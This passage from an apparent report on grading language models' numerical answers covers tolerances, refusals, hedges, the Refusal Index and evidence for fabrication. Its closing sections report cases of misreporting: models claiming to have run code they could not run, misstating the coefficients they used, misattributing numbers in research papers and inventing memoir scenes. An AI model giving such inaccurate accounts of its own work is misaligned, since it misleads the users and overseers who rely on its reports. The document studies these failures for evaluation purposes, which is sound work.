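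The choice of tolerance can change scores substantially. On questions about charts, *ChartAgent* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini got 30.4% right at a tolerance of 0.1%, 44.0% at 5% and 51.1% at 15%. In *QCBench* (2025), a chemistry test, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from about 33% to about 66% as the tolerance widened, although the ranking of the 24 models stayed fairly stable. The gaps between models can still change. When *WirelessBench* (2026) tightened its usual tolerance to 0.1%, GPT-4o fell from 68.0% to 51.8%, while a system that worked out its answers with tools fell only from 84.6% to 79.1%. These tests measure calculation or chart reading, and tolerance may affect scores differently when models recall figures from memory.

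The choice of tolerance can also change the result in the invented example. Suppose the evaluator graded at a tolerance of 1%, and 7 of the 28 contradicted figures were off by between 1% and 5%. Widening the tolerance to 5% would raise the number of confirmed figures from 42 to 49 and lower the number of contradicted ones from 28 to 21. The share confirmed among figures with a reference value would rise from 60% to 70%, while the 70 unresolved figures would stay unresolved.

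No tolerance is right for every purpose, but an evaluator can justify a choice. Nusrat changed the decimal inputs of each calculation by up to 0.05%, recorded how much the answer changed, and added an allowance for rounding the result. He then took the tightest standard tolerance that covered nearly all the changes, which was 1% for most calculations. For a published statistic, the evaluator could instead base the tolerance on how much its editions differ and how people usually round it. *FinChain* (2025) checked tolerances against experts' ratings of financial reasoning. The correlation with the ratings was highest at 5% (0.64), but it was 0.60 at both 1% and 50%, which is weak support for any particular value. The evaluator should choose the tolerance before seeing the answers and publish the size of each error, so that readers can apply a different tolerance.

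### One tolerance for every question

*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) accepts any answer within 15% of the reference value on all 206 of its numerical questions about nuclear engineering. This tolerance is meant to allow for rounding and slightly different constants. If the reference value is 200 kg, the grader accepts anything from 170 to 230 kg. For a count of 7, it also accepts 6 and 8, whereas SimpleQA Verified would accept only 7. For Edinburgh Castle, it would accept about 1.8 to 2.4 million visitors.

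The published code can also count a reply as incorrect without measuring its distance from the reference value. It tries to convert the whole reply into a number and skips the reply if that fails. But it divides the number of correct answers by the number of all replies, so a skipped reply lowers the score as much as a wrong figure would. The code skips refusals, but also "200 kg", "about 200" and "1,200", whose comma the conversion can't handle. If a reference value were zero, dividing by it would fail and no answer could be correct.

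The printed settings also end the model's reply at the first full stop. A reply of "3.7" would be cut to "3" and marked wrong, while "12.6" would be cut to "12" and still pass. Yuchi and colleagues may have run their tests with other settings, but anyone reusing the code as printed should check the stop setting.

These details make low scores hard to interpret. Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 3.1% on the numerical questions, against 38.3% on yes-or-no questions and 51.6% on short verbal ones. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that it struggles with multi-step calculations. It may also have lost marks by adding units or words to its numbers, and we can't tell from the score how much each problem contributed.

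An answer's formatting can have a large effect on whether it is marked correct. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) graded answers about Indian financial rules first by matching text and then with a judge model. For the model that came last under text matching, the judge accepted 93.9% of the answers that text matching had rejected. Some of those acceptances may be mistakes, since human readers sided with the judge on fewer than half of the items where it disagreed with a second judge. Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by extracting the number and its unit before applying a tolerance, and by counting refusals and unreadable answers separately.

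### When the reference value is a range

If a survey estimates a castle's admissions at between 38,000 and 42,000, the evaluator can accept any answer in that range and measure the error of any other answer from the nearer end. An answer of 41,200 has no error, and an answer of 45,000 is 3,000 too high. If the range already includes a tolerance, as in SimpleQA Verified, the evaluator should not add another.

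When two sources conflict because they define a quantity differently, the evaluator should keep two reference values, each with its own definition and tolerance. Suppose one source gives 30,000 admissions because it counts only paying adults, and another gives 50,000 because it counts everyone. Accepting any answer in between would mark 41,200 correct, though neither source supports it. A range makes more sense when the sources measured the same thing imprecisely. Even then, a range of 10,000 to 100,000 would accept almost any plausible answer, so the evaluator should report how wide the accepted ranges are.

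### When the answer is a range

A model may also answer with an interval, such as "between 38,000 and 44,000". Nusrat's grader marks every such answer wrong, which suits calculations with one correct result but penalises a model for expressing real uncertainty. Accepting every interval that contains the reference value is too lenient, because "between one and a billion" would nearly always be right.

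The interval score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain for forecasts of disease, takes both width and accuracy into account. The model gives a lower end l and an upper end u, along with how confident it is that the true value y lies between them. The evaluator writes that confidence as 1 − α, so α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. A lower score is better:

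- If y lies inside the interval, the score is u − l.
- If y lies below the interval, the score is (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y).
- If y lies above the interval, the score is (u − l) + (2/α) × (y − u).

For a 90% interval, 2/α is 20, so each visitor by which the interval misses costs as much as 20 visitors of extra width. If the true number of admissions is 40,000, three possible answers score as follows:

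| 90% interval | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38,000 to 44,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| 41,000 to 42,000 | 1,000 | 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 | 21,000 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 90,000 | 0 | 90,000 |

The score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster can't expect to do better by reporting an interval other than the one it believes. A score that gives credit for near misses can lack this property. Bracher and colleagues mention a flu-forecasting contest that, until its 2018/2019 edition, used an improper score, which counted the probability forecasters had placed close to the observed value.

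An evaluator needs to specify a confidence level, because the penalty depends on it. The score is also in the unit of the question, so questions about millions of visitors will dominate an average unless the evaluator takes logarithms first. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, avoided this problem with units by asking for powers of ten. They tested small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on estimation questions, and the models' 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely helped; GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time at the 90% level and 64% at the 99% level. Larger and newer models may do better. Epstein and colleagues could correct the intervals by widening them, but they needed questions with known answers to work out by how much.

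The interval score has the same limitation, since it can't be computed without y. A reference range only bounds the score. If the evaluator knows that admissions were between 38,000 and 42,000, the interval from 38,000 to 44,000 scores 6,000 wherever the true value falls in that range. The interval from 41,000 to 42,000 could score anything from 1,000 to 61,000, so the evaluator can't tell which answer was better. With no reference value, the evaluator can compare only the widths, and choosing the model with the narrowest intervals could mean choosing the most overconfident one.

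## How refusals and hedged answers are told apart

An evaluator must decide whether a reply gives a figure before measuring how far that figure is from a reference value. In the invented example, 40 of the 200 replies were refusals and 20 were non-committal answers, so 60 gave no figure. Most replies are easy to sort, but doubt can be worded in many ways, and published tests treat some of these wordings differently. A grader who counts hedged figures as refusals changes the scores by leaving those figures out of the error calculation.

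### From a flat refusal to a confident figure

Suppose the question is how many people a castle admitted in 1987. The table sorts ten invented replies.

| Kind of reply | Invented reply | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Policy refusal | "I can't give out visitor numbers, for security reasons." | Refusal on policy grounds |
| Admission of ignorance | "I don't know how many people visited that year." | Refusal for lack of knowledge |
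| Request for clarification | "Do you mean the keep or the whole site?" | Non-committal answer |
| Claim that no data exist | "Nobody counted visitors before 1990." | Non-committal answer |
| Denial of the event | "The castle was closed all year, so it admitted nobody." | Committed figure of zero |
| List of candidates | "It could have been 30,000, 41,000 or 50,000." | Non-committal answer |
| Bound | "More than 30,000." | Committed range with no upper end |
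| Approximate figure | "Around 41,000." | Committed figure |
| Figure with a disclaimer | "I'm not certain, so check with the operator, but it was 41,200." | Committed figure with a hedge |
| Confident figure | "41,200." | Committed figure |

The response "Nobody counted visitors before 1990" doesn't answer the question, but it makes a factual claim that old ticket books could disprove. The evaluator should therefore record such claims separately from admissions of ignorance and check them where possible.

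A bound can also be wrong, which is a reason to class it as a committed range. For example, "more than 30,000" is false if the true total is 25,000. But a model can avoid being wrong by setting a lower bound low enough, so the evaluator should report confirmed bounds separately from confirmed figures.

Some replies refuse in one sentence and answer in the next. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which studies questions that cannot be answered from the accompanying image, gives each response a main label of either an attempted answer or one of three kinds of refusal. A separate yes-or-no label records whether the response contains both refusal language and a real attempt to answer. An evaluator of numerical answers can similarly classify such a reply by the number it gives and record the refusal wording separately.

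Searching for cautious words is a poor way to find refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) coded the wording of refusals from 16 models and found no hedging in any of them, so a search for "perhaps" or "I think" would have missed every refusal.

### The rules in SimpleQA Verified

When Haas and colleagues revised the SimpleQA grading instructions, they added a rule for replies that mention several possible answers. If the reply gives one of them as its final answer, the judge model grades that answer as correct or incorrect. Otherwise, the grade is "not attempted". The rule is meant to keep models from improving their scores by listing several guesses.

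The instructions illustrate the rule with the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha:

- "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is correct.
- A reply that it "may be the case" that a child is named James is incorrect, because it commits to a wrong name.
- A reply that offers three different pairs of names and chooses none is not attempted.
- "Barack Obama does not have any children" is incorrect, but a reply that it cannot find any information about the number of his children is not attempted.

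A reply that declines the question can still be incorrect. One example combines an admission of not knowing the names with the claim that Obama has three children, which contradicts the reference answer. A grader needs the reference answer to notice the error.

An extra rule applies to numerical answers. In the earlier example of a paper with 120k citations, the accepted range is 118k to 122k. "100k" counts as incorrect, but "around 100k" and "more than 50k" count as not attempted.

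There is a case for treating "around 100k" this way. The phrase gives an approximate count, and some readers would think 120,000 close enough, so marking the reply incorrect would demand more precision than the wording implies. The grader also cannot tell how wide a range "around" is meant to cover. The case is stronger for "more than 50k", which is true but less specific than the question required.

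But 100k is almost 17% below the reference value, and the accepted range already allows for some imprecision. The rule for numbers is also hard to reconcile with the rule for names, because a wrong name is still marked incorrect when hedged with "may be the case", while a wrong number hedged with "around" is not. The instructions don't cover "around 120k". If the judge model accepts that as correct, a model can gain credit by giving an approximate answer without the risk of being marked incorrect.

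The way hedged answers are classified could have a large effect on a score. If 8 of the 28 contradicted figures in the invented example had "around" in front of them, moving those 8 to "not attempted" would raise the confirmed share of checked figures from 42 of 70 (60%) to 42 of 62 (68%), although no figure had changed.

For most purposes the objections seem stronger, because a reader who needs a number will probably write down 100,000 whether the answer says "100,000" or "around 100,000". It is simpler to count every "around" figure as a committed answer, note the wording, and decide in advance whether approximate figures get a wider tolerance.

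### What confused the grader

Haas and colleagues found the weak points of the old instructions with the regrading test described earlier, in which the judge model graded each reply ten times. They ran it at a temperature of 2.0. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and 2.0 is high, so a reply near the border between two grades was likely to receive both.

Four kinds of reply often confused the judge. Two raised doubts about correctness: correct answers with extra information, and the approximately correct numbers already described. In the other two, the judge wavered over whether the model had attempted the question:

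- The reply claimed that the information didn't exist or was hard to find. Asked for the full name of a Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán, born in 1988, one model replied that it could find no such player in the main databases. It suggested that he might have played at a lower level.
- The reply was a soft refusal. Asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model answered that the series gives no exact number but makes clear that he had been there a very long time. The reference answer was 7.

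The second reply shows why such cases are hard. It gives no number, so it reads as a refusal, but it also claims that the series never states one, which the reference answer contradicts. In response, Haas and colleagues added more examples of evasive replies to the instructions. They searched for difficult cases at an unusually high temperature, so their test doesn't show how often the judge errs in normal use.

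The September 2025 results are dated, but they show how widely models could differ in how often they attempted a question. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5%. On the questions they attempted, the two were almost equally accurate, at 55.9% and 54.1%. The results table also lists a "hedged" share for each model. The attempted and hedged shares add up to 100% for every model, so "hedged" there means "not attempted". It includes flat refusals and excludes hedged answers in which the model committed to a figure.

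### Other ways to grade the same reply

The judge model would grade the figure in the hypothetical reply "I don't know, but it was probably 41,200" under the SimpleQA Verified rules. Other tests have rules that would likely give different results.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. One example in the grading instructions concerns who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment about fake barns. The reference answer is Carl Ginet. A reply that the model is not aware of who proposed it, "but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet", counts as not attempted because it admits to not knowing. SimpleQA Verified would give the same grade, but because the reply names two people without choosing one. The two tests would probably grade the castle reply differently, since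 it admits ignorance but gives a single figure.

Jackson and colleagues also use a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers at the wrong level of detail. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct and "25" is partially correct. This keeps a rounded figure separate from both a wrong one and a refusal. But the grade is hard to apply consistently. Under their instructions, "100.2 million" is correct for a reference value of 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct for a reference value of 28 million.

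A still broader definition comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. They count a reply as an abstention if it refrains from answering directly, and their examples include expressing uncertainty, adding caveats and answering only part of the question. The castle reply could qualify. This suits their purpose, which was to learn whether models notice that a question has no definite answer. They collected six kinds of such questions:

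- questions to which nobody knows the answer
- questions with a false premise
- questions whose answer may have changed since the model's training
- questions of personal opinion
- questions about a situation described in too little detail
- questions where the user's intention is unclear

An evaluator who applied this definition to numerical answers would miss many numbers that readers might rely on. The definition is also hard to automate, since the judge model that Kirichenko and colleagues used agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

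Mohammadi takes the opposite view in the part-level scheme described earlier: "A hedge does not cancel a claim". In that scheme, a judge model gave each part of a three-part question one of six verdicts.

| | The material covers this part | The material does not cover this part |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers from the material | Correct answer | – |
| The model answers and adds an unsupported claim | Answer plus claim | – |
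| The model makes a claim of its own | – | Unsupported claim |
| The model makes no claim | Unnecessary withholding | Correct withholding |
| The model declines on safety or policy grounds | Refusal | Refusal |

A model can withhold an answer by replying "I don't know", referring the user elsewhere, or skipping that part of the question. But if it replies "I don't know, but it usually depends on X", it is still making a claim about what the answer depends on.

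Mohammadi counted policy refusals separately, which changed the measured rates. Each model faced 200 parts that the material didn't cover. Without an instruction to stay within the material, Llama 3.1 8B made unsupported claims on 161 of the 178 parts it didn't refuse (90%), and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 140 of 196 (71%). Counting the refusals as correct withholding would have lowered the rates to about 81% and 70%, and shrunk the gap between the models from 19 points to about 11, only because Llama refused more often. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and to point out the gaps cut the rates to 6% and 0%.

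### How reliably people apply the rules

Mohammadi compared his own labels with the judge model's in three rounds of 30 parts each. They agreed on 28 parts in the first round. After he added the "answer plus claim" verdict, they agreed on only 18, and he traced five of the twelve disagreements to his own mistakes, four of them over refusals. With clearer rules, they agreed on 20 in the third round. He concludes that he and the judge could easily tell an answered part from an unanswered one but had trouble telling a plain answer from one that slightly strengthened the material.

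His choice of judge also affected the results. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the share of Haiku's covered parts marked as having an added claim rose from 25% to 56% under the default prompt, and Haiku's lead over Llama in overall accuracy disappeared. This was a small pilot with one human labeller, but it suggests that a comparison between models should not rest on one judge's reading of fine distinctions.

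Deciding only whether a reply gives an answer seems easier to automate. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to decide this for replies that a program couldn't read. The model's decisions matched human labels on all 40 replies in a first sample, and on 19 of 20 further replies chosen because they contained refusal wording or were borderline.

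Human raters can share a mistake even on this simple decision. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five models. Each question came in a clear version and in one that left out what it was about, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" with no chief named. They counted a reply that only requested the missing information as an abstention. Two raters labelled the replies and agreed well on correctness (Cohen's kappa 0.853).

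A later audit found that the raters had labelled 247 refusals and requests for clarification as answers, mostly as incorrect ones. The sample that both raters scored included 19 of these replies, and both had marked all of them incorrect. After the audit, 239 replies to the incomplete questions were labelled as abstentions, and 238 of those had previously carried another label. With the old labels, the error rate on those questions would have been as high as 68% instead of 52%. Raters who agree may be following the same wrong rule, so agreement doesn't show that they followed the written one. An evaluator can catch this mistake early by giving raters a few replies of each kind whose correct label is already settled.

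### The Refusal Index

Once the evaluator has sorted the refusals, a natural question is whether the model refused the right questions. A good refusal spares the reader a wrong figure, while a bad one withholds a figure that would have been right. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, designed the Refusal Index to measure this. It takes two passes:

1. In the first pass, the model may answer or refuse each question.
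2. In the second pass, the model has to answer the questions it refused.
3. A judge model compares all the answers with reference answers. Each question then belongs to one of four groups: answered and right, answered and wrong, refused but right when forced, or refused and wrong when forced.

The Refusal Index is the Spearman rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model refuses and the probability that it gets the answer wrong. It measures how closely the two probabilities agree in how they rank the questions. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, 0 if there is no relation, and negative if the model tends to refuse the questions it is less likely to get wrong.

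A single reply doesn't reveal a probability, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from the sizes of the four groups. They assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for refusal and one for difficulty, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model refuses when the first score passes a threshold and errs when the second passes another. The overall refusal and error rates fix the thresholds. Pan and colleagues then find the ρ that best fits the four groups and convert it:

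Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

The calculation normally needs a computer, but it is simple if the model refuses half of all questions and would get half of all questions wrong. In that case, ρ = sin(2π(p − 0.25)), where p is the share of all questions that the model refuses and would get wrong. If refusal and error are unrelated, p is 0.25 and the index is 0. If p is 0.35, ρ is about 0.59 and the index is about 0.57.

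Pan and colleagues applied the index to 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on SimpleQA. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest, at 0.52. GPT-4.1 scored 0.28 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 0.12. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index between models. Across four prompts that made five of the models more or less cautious, the index varied much less than the F1 score. Its standard deviation averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 22% for F1. The prompts thus changed how often a model refused, but had little effect on how well it chose which questions to refuse.

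The index also has weaknesses. Across eight test settings, it ranked the models less consistently than the F1 score did, with agreement of 0.47 for the index and 0.90 for F1, where 1 is perfect. Its advantage appeared only after Pan and colleagues removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate from both measures. They also count a refusal in the second pass as a wrong answer, so a model that keeps refusing would appear to refuse mainly questions it can't answer, though they report that most models rarely keep refusing. They limit the index to refusals for lack of knowledge, since there is no reason to expect policy refusals to depend on a question's difficulty.

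Every step after the second pass needs reference values. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example forced the model to answer the 60 questions without a committed figure, found reference values for all of them, and saw that 30 answers (50%) were wrong. The evaluator still couldn't tell whether the index was positive or negative, because that depends on how this rate compares with the error rate on the 140 committed figures, of which 28 were contradicted and 70 unresolved. If all the unresolved figures were right, the error rate on committed figures would be 20%, and the model would have held back on the harder questions. If they were all wrong, it would be 70%, meaning the model had held back on the easier ones.

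Pan and colleagues ran into the same problem with two sets of questions, one with texts that contradicted each other and one with texts that didn't contain the answer. Neither set had reference answers, so they mixed each with an equal number of answerable questions that did. The average index for five models was 0.24 and 0.32 on the mixtures, compared with 0.48 on the answerable questions alone. The lower scores suggest that the models were worse at choosing which questions to refuse when the text offered no answer, but each score also reflects the answerable half of the mixture.

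### What refusals show without reference values

Without reference values, an evaluator can still report how often a model refused, what reasons it gave, how often it claimed that no data existed, and how these results changed with the prompt. A second pass can show whether the model will produce a figure when required to. But that figure may be a guess, so it doesn't show that the model had the information when it refused.

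How often current models refuse depends on the test. Under Epoch AI's guessing-game prompt, described earlier, they refused less than 1% of the time on average. Jackson and colleagues told models that it was better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer, and the most cautious model they tested in 2025 attempted only 42% of the questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) covers newer models and gives each a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong and left about 10% unanswered or only partly answered. The same calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 37% unanswered or partly answered. Gemini 4 Argon was even more cautious when it lacked the answer. Only 4% of its replies that weren't correct were wrong answers, and the rest were partial answers or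 refusals.

Hedges are even harder to interpret than refusals. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Using hedges to separate wrong answers from right ones scored 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Few of their questions asked for figures, and the result may differ for other models. Still, an evaluator with 70 unresolved figures has no good reason to treat the hedged ones as wrong or the confident ones as right.

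## What must be shown before a figure is called fabricated

A figure is fabricated if a model presents it as fact without basing it on a source, a calculation or a memory of the fact. Unlike "contradicted", the term describes where a figure came from, not how it compares with the evidence. If a model invents an attendance of 41,200 for a castle and the ticket books happen to show the same number, the figure is confirmed but still fabricated. If the true attendance was 14,200 and the model repeats a guidebook's misprint of 41,200, the figure is wrong but not fabricated. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive, which an evaluator couldn't observe.

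A figure can be wrong for several reasons. The table uses an example in which the model gives 41,200 for 1987 and the ticket books show 38,000.

| Origin of the figure | What happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The model added up the right monthly totals and made a slip | Its working has correct inputs and a wrong step |
| Outdated value | The operator first published 41,200 and later revised it | An earlier edition gives 41,200 |
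| Estimate presented as fact | The model scaled up from similar castles and didn't say so | Its reasoning trace contains the estimate |
| Real number attached to the wrong thing | 41,200 is the attendance for 1988 | A record gives 41,200 for that year |
| Fabrication | Nothing about this castle's attendance lay behind the number | Evidence about how the model produced the answer |

The line between an estimate and a fabrication is the hardest to draw. A model that averages the attendance of three similar castles has made an estimate, and the fault is that the answer doesn't label it as one. The figure is fabricated if the model calculated nothing and produced a number only because this kind of answer needs one. Either process can produce "41,200", and an evaluator can't tell which one did without a record of the model's working.

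### From a failed search to a charge of fabrication

An evaluator who can't trace a figure may reason, "I found no source, so the model made it up." Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The evaluator searched for the figure and found no source for it.
2. If a source existed, the search would have found it.
3. If no source exists today, the model never had one.
4. If the model had no source, it did not work the figure out from other facts.

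The first premise fails if the evaluator searched for the wrong thing. A search for "41,200" will miss a page that gives the figure as "41.2 thousand" or lists only the twelve monthly totals that add up to it.

The second can fail even when the evaluator has all the relevant files. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied papers by AI research agents, which are language-model programs that run experiments and write them up. Human annotators checked 211 reported results and traced 158 of them to the agents' own result files. A matching program using the same files certified a number only if the surrounding words also fitted. It missed 80 of those 158, so 63% of the 126 numbers it didn't certify had a source. The program was strict by design, but a person searching the web for an obscure statistic may not do better.

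A failed search is stronger evidence that a figure has no source when the search finds most sources that exist. Suppose 20 of 100 figures have no source. A search that finds half of the existing sources will miss 40 of the other 80 figures, so it fails for 60 figures, of which only 20 (33%) have no source. A search that finds 95% of existing sources will miss only 4, so it fails for 24 figures, of which 20 (83%) have no source. An evaluator can estimate what share of existing sources a search finds by running it on equally obscure figures whose sources are known.

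The third premise leaves out sources that have disappeared or that the evaluator can't reach. A web page may have gone offline after the model's training, or the figure may come from a book that isn't online. Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data to find out.

The fourth premise does not account for unrecorded calculations. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' annotators found six numbers with no support anywhere in the agents' files. Some were quoted from earlier literature, and others looked like values that an agent had derived while writing and never saved. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the files alone don't justify calling any of the six fabricated.

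### The audit of a machine-written memoir

In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (August 2026), Renze reported an audit of a book about her own life. She had used several OpenAI models to draft 366 daily entries, each built around a first-person memory. A language-model auditor then compared the central scene of each entry with her two memoirs, her published writing and talks, and other records.

| Verdict | What the auditor found | Days |
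|---|---|---|
| Verified | The record supports the specific scene | 12 (3.3%) |
| Weak | The person or setting is real, but the record doesn't support the scene | 227 (62.0%) |
| Unverified | Nothing in the record connects to the scene | 108 (29.5%) |
| Contradicted | The scene asserts something false about her life | 19 (5.2%) |

Renze reports that 354 of the 366 days, or 96.7%, failed verification. She reserves "fabricated" for the 19 contradicted days, because a scene that nobody recorded may still have happened. An earlier, less careful summary of the same audit put the number of days with "a fabricated anecdote" at about 350. The same verdicts can thus yield a fabrication rate of 5% or 96%, depending on which ones are counted as fabrication.

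The audit graded scenes, so its percentages don't apply directly to figures. But one disputed entry involves a number, the 80-hour weeks that Renze is said to have worked at the software company Evernote. Her job there is well documented, but her weekly hours are not. The original auditor called the entry unverified, and two other language models that rechecked a sample called it weak. A text search for "eighty hour" found a match in her memoir, but the passage was about 480 hours of training at another company.

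If the record is right, a "contradicted" verdict shows that a claim is false, but it doesn't prove fabrication, because a false claim can be a garbled version of a true one. Some of the book's recurring errors, such as naming the wrong talk as Renze's first keynote, could have arisen that way. The verdicts are also uncertain. The auditor flagged statements about Renze's education as false, but she then confirmed that they were true. In a sample of 60 days, the original auditor marked two as contradicted and one of the rechecking models marked six, but only one day was marked by both.

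Better evidence of fabrication comes from what the models were given. Their documented input was a template, two sample entries with some personal facts, and a quotation for the day. Renze gave the same material to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 for 60 of the days, and raters could verify none of the 120 resulting scenes. When GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from her records, raters could verify 10 of its 60 scenes.

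A model that must recount a stranger's memory from a quotation will probably invent one, whether or not a record contradicts it. The 5.2% is therefore likely too low for a fabrication rate, even if some of those 19 days contain mistakes rather than fabrications. Renze can't rule out that the original models drew on facts about her from their training or from earlier in the conversations, so the true rate is unknown.

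### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined papers from a test called *Into the Unknown*, in which nine AI agents each tackled 15 open research problems. A judge model passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked where the unsupported numbers came from, because commentary on such failures tends to call them fabrication. Of the 53 unsupported numbers in their sample, 47 appeared in the agent's files as the value of something else. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, they estimated this share at 81%.

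Their examples include:

- an error of 0.045 that was really a standard deviation from a different experiment
- a score of 0.9992, reported for the proposed method, that belonged to the baseline
- an "average" over three runs that was the result of a single run
- a multiplier of 1.57 whose only match was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds

They conclude that the typical failure is misattribution rather than invention, but another of their results weakens this inference. They altered the last digits of 1,351 reported numbers so that the values were certainly wrong, and 88% of the altered numbers still appeared somewhere in the files, compared with 89% of the 53 unsupported numbers. Even if the agents had invented all 53, chance matches might have produced a similar share.

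The individual cases are more informative than the split. A score of 0.9992 recorded under the same measure for the neighbouring run is probably a mix-up. The 1.57 seconds is probably unrelated to the multiplier, whose source is unclear. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few matches were with unrelated lines like this one, so misattribution may well be the main failure in these papers. To show misattribution for a particular figure, an evaluator needs a plausible explanation of how the number got from the place where it appears to the claim in the answer.

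### False citations and calculations that never ran

A model's answer often includes an explanation of where its figure came from, which the evaluator can check even without a reference value. If the answer cites a tourist board's annual report, the evaluator can look for the figure there. Before calling the citation false, they should check whether the figure comes from a different edition, is in a different unit, or is a total that the report gives only in parts.

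Citations that fail this check used to be common. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), which found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences that commercial search chatbots wrote. An unsupported sentence may still be true and just have the wrong link.

A false citation doesn't prove that the model invented the number. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave models encyclopedia passages along with questions that contained made-up facts. Some replies began by attributing the made-up fact to the passage, for example that the Normans recorded 24 charters a year. The attribution was false, but the number had come from the question.

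If the cited report doesn't exist, or the model quotes a sentence that isn't in it, the model has fabricated the source. Calling the figure fabricated requires further evidence, such as a figure that keeps changing when the evaluator repeats the question.

An evaluator can also check whether a model ran the calculation it describes. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 436 problems in atmospheric science. In one condition the models wrote a program, which the testers' software ran, and in the other they answered in prose. The models couldn't run code themselves in either condition, so any claim to have run code and seen the result was false.

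Ran and colleagues searched the stored replies from eight model set-ups for such claims and flagged 26. Two automated annotators then classified each flagged reply using a written rule. A reply counted as fabricated if it presented a completed run as fact, and as honest if it stated an intention, hedged, worked the answer out by hand or described what the program would return. They agreed on 25 of the 26. Two experts then read the ten replies judged fabricated, along with the code and its real output, and confirmed the judgment in every case.

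Eight of the ten cases came from two ClimateGPT models, which their developers had adapted for climate topics. The other two came from Qwen-3.6-27B. The search found none in the leading models. Ten is a minimum, because the search relied on typical wording and left out reasoning traces. Ran and colleagues present the cases as proof that the behaviour occurs, not as an estimate of how often.

These ten records establish only that the run was fabricated. The figure in such a reply could still come from memory or from arithmetic that the model did in its text. The case that the figure is also fabricated is much stronger if the reply contains no other working and the supposed run is its only stated basis.

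In a milder form of misreporting, the model calculates a figure but misstates its method. One problem, on how a pollution plume spreads, required the Turner coefficients. GPT-5.5 stated that it had used them but used the Briggs coefficients instead. Its figure wasn't fabricated, because it came from a calculation.

On the same problem, Qwen-3.5-397B replaced part of the Briggs formula with an exponent of 0.90. One kilometre downwind, this gives a sideways spread of about 40 metres instead of 76. Ran and colleagues call the exponent invented, but a half-remembered formula from another textbook would look the same.

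### Questions built to have no answer

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* argues that answers alone can't show whether a model knows what it is talking about. Its example is a question about what a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto concluded about mitochondrial decay. The honest reply is to give the conclusion if the study exists and to decline if it doesn't, but the question reads the same either way.

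Suppose the model must be honest with a probability of at least 1 − ε, both when the study exists and when it doesn't. It would have to state the conclusion with at least that probability in the first case and decline with at least that probability in the second. If the model behaves the same in both cases, the two probabilities add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5, so no model can meet both requirements. Training on the study could change the model's behaviour, so the argument applies best to facts so obscure that they left no trace in training.

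An evaluator can avoid the problem by writing questions that are known to have no answer. The same paper used questions about syndromes with made-up names, a conference talk that never took place, and invented treaties. The four model families it tested reported their highest confidence on the plausible inventions, so a confident tone doesn't show that an answer is not fabricated.

For numerical answers, the evaluator could ask how many people visited a made-up castle in 1987, after checking that no real castle has that name. Since the castle has no attendance figure, a model that states one as fact has fabricated it. The evaluator should count labelled guesses separately, because the model doesn't present them as fact.

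The fabrication rate on such control questions is the number of figures presented as fact divided by the number of questions. If the evaluator in the invented example adds 50 made-up castles and the model states an attendance figure as fact for 15 of them, the rate is 30%.

The 30% control rate measures how often the model states a figure when it has no basis for one. It does not follow that the model fabricated 30% of its answers to the 200 real questions, because nobody knows the number, k, of those questions for which it had no basis for a figure. If the same rate held for those k questions, the model would have fabricated about 0.3k figures and given no figure about 0.7k times. Only 60 of the 200 replies gave no figure, so k could be at most about 86, and the model would have fabricated at most about 26 figures.

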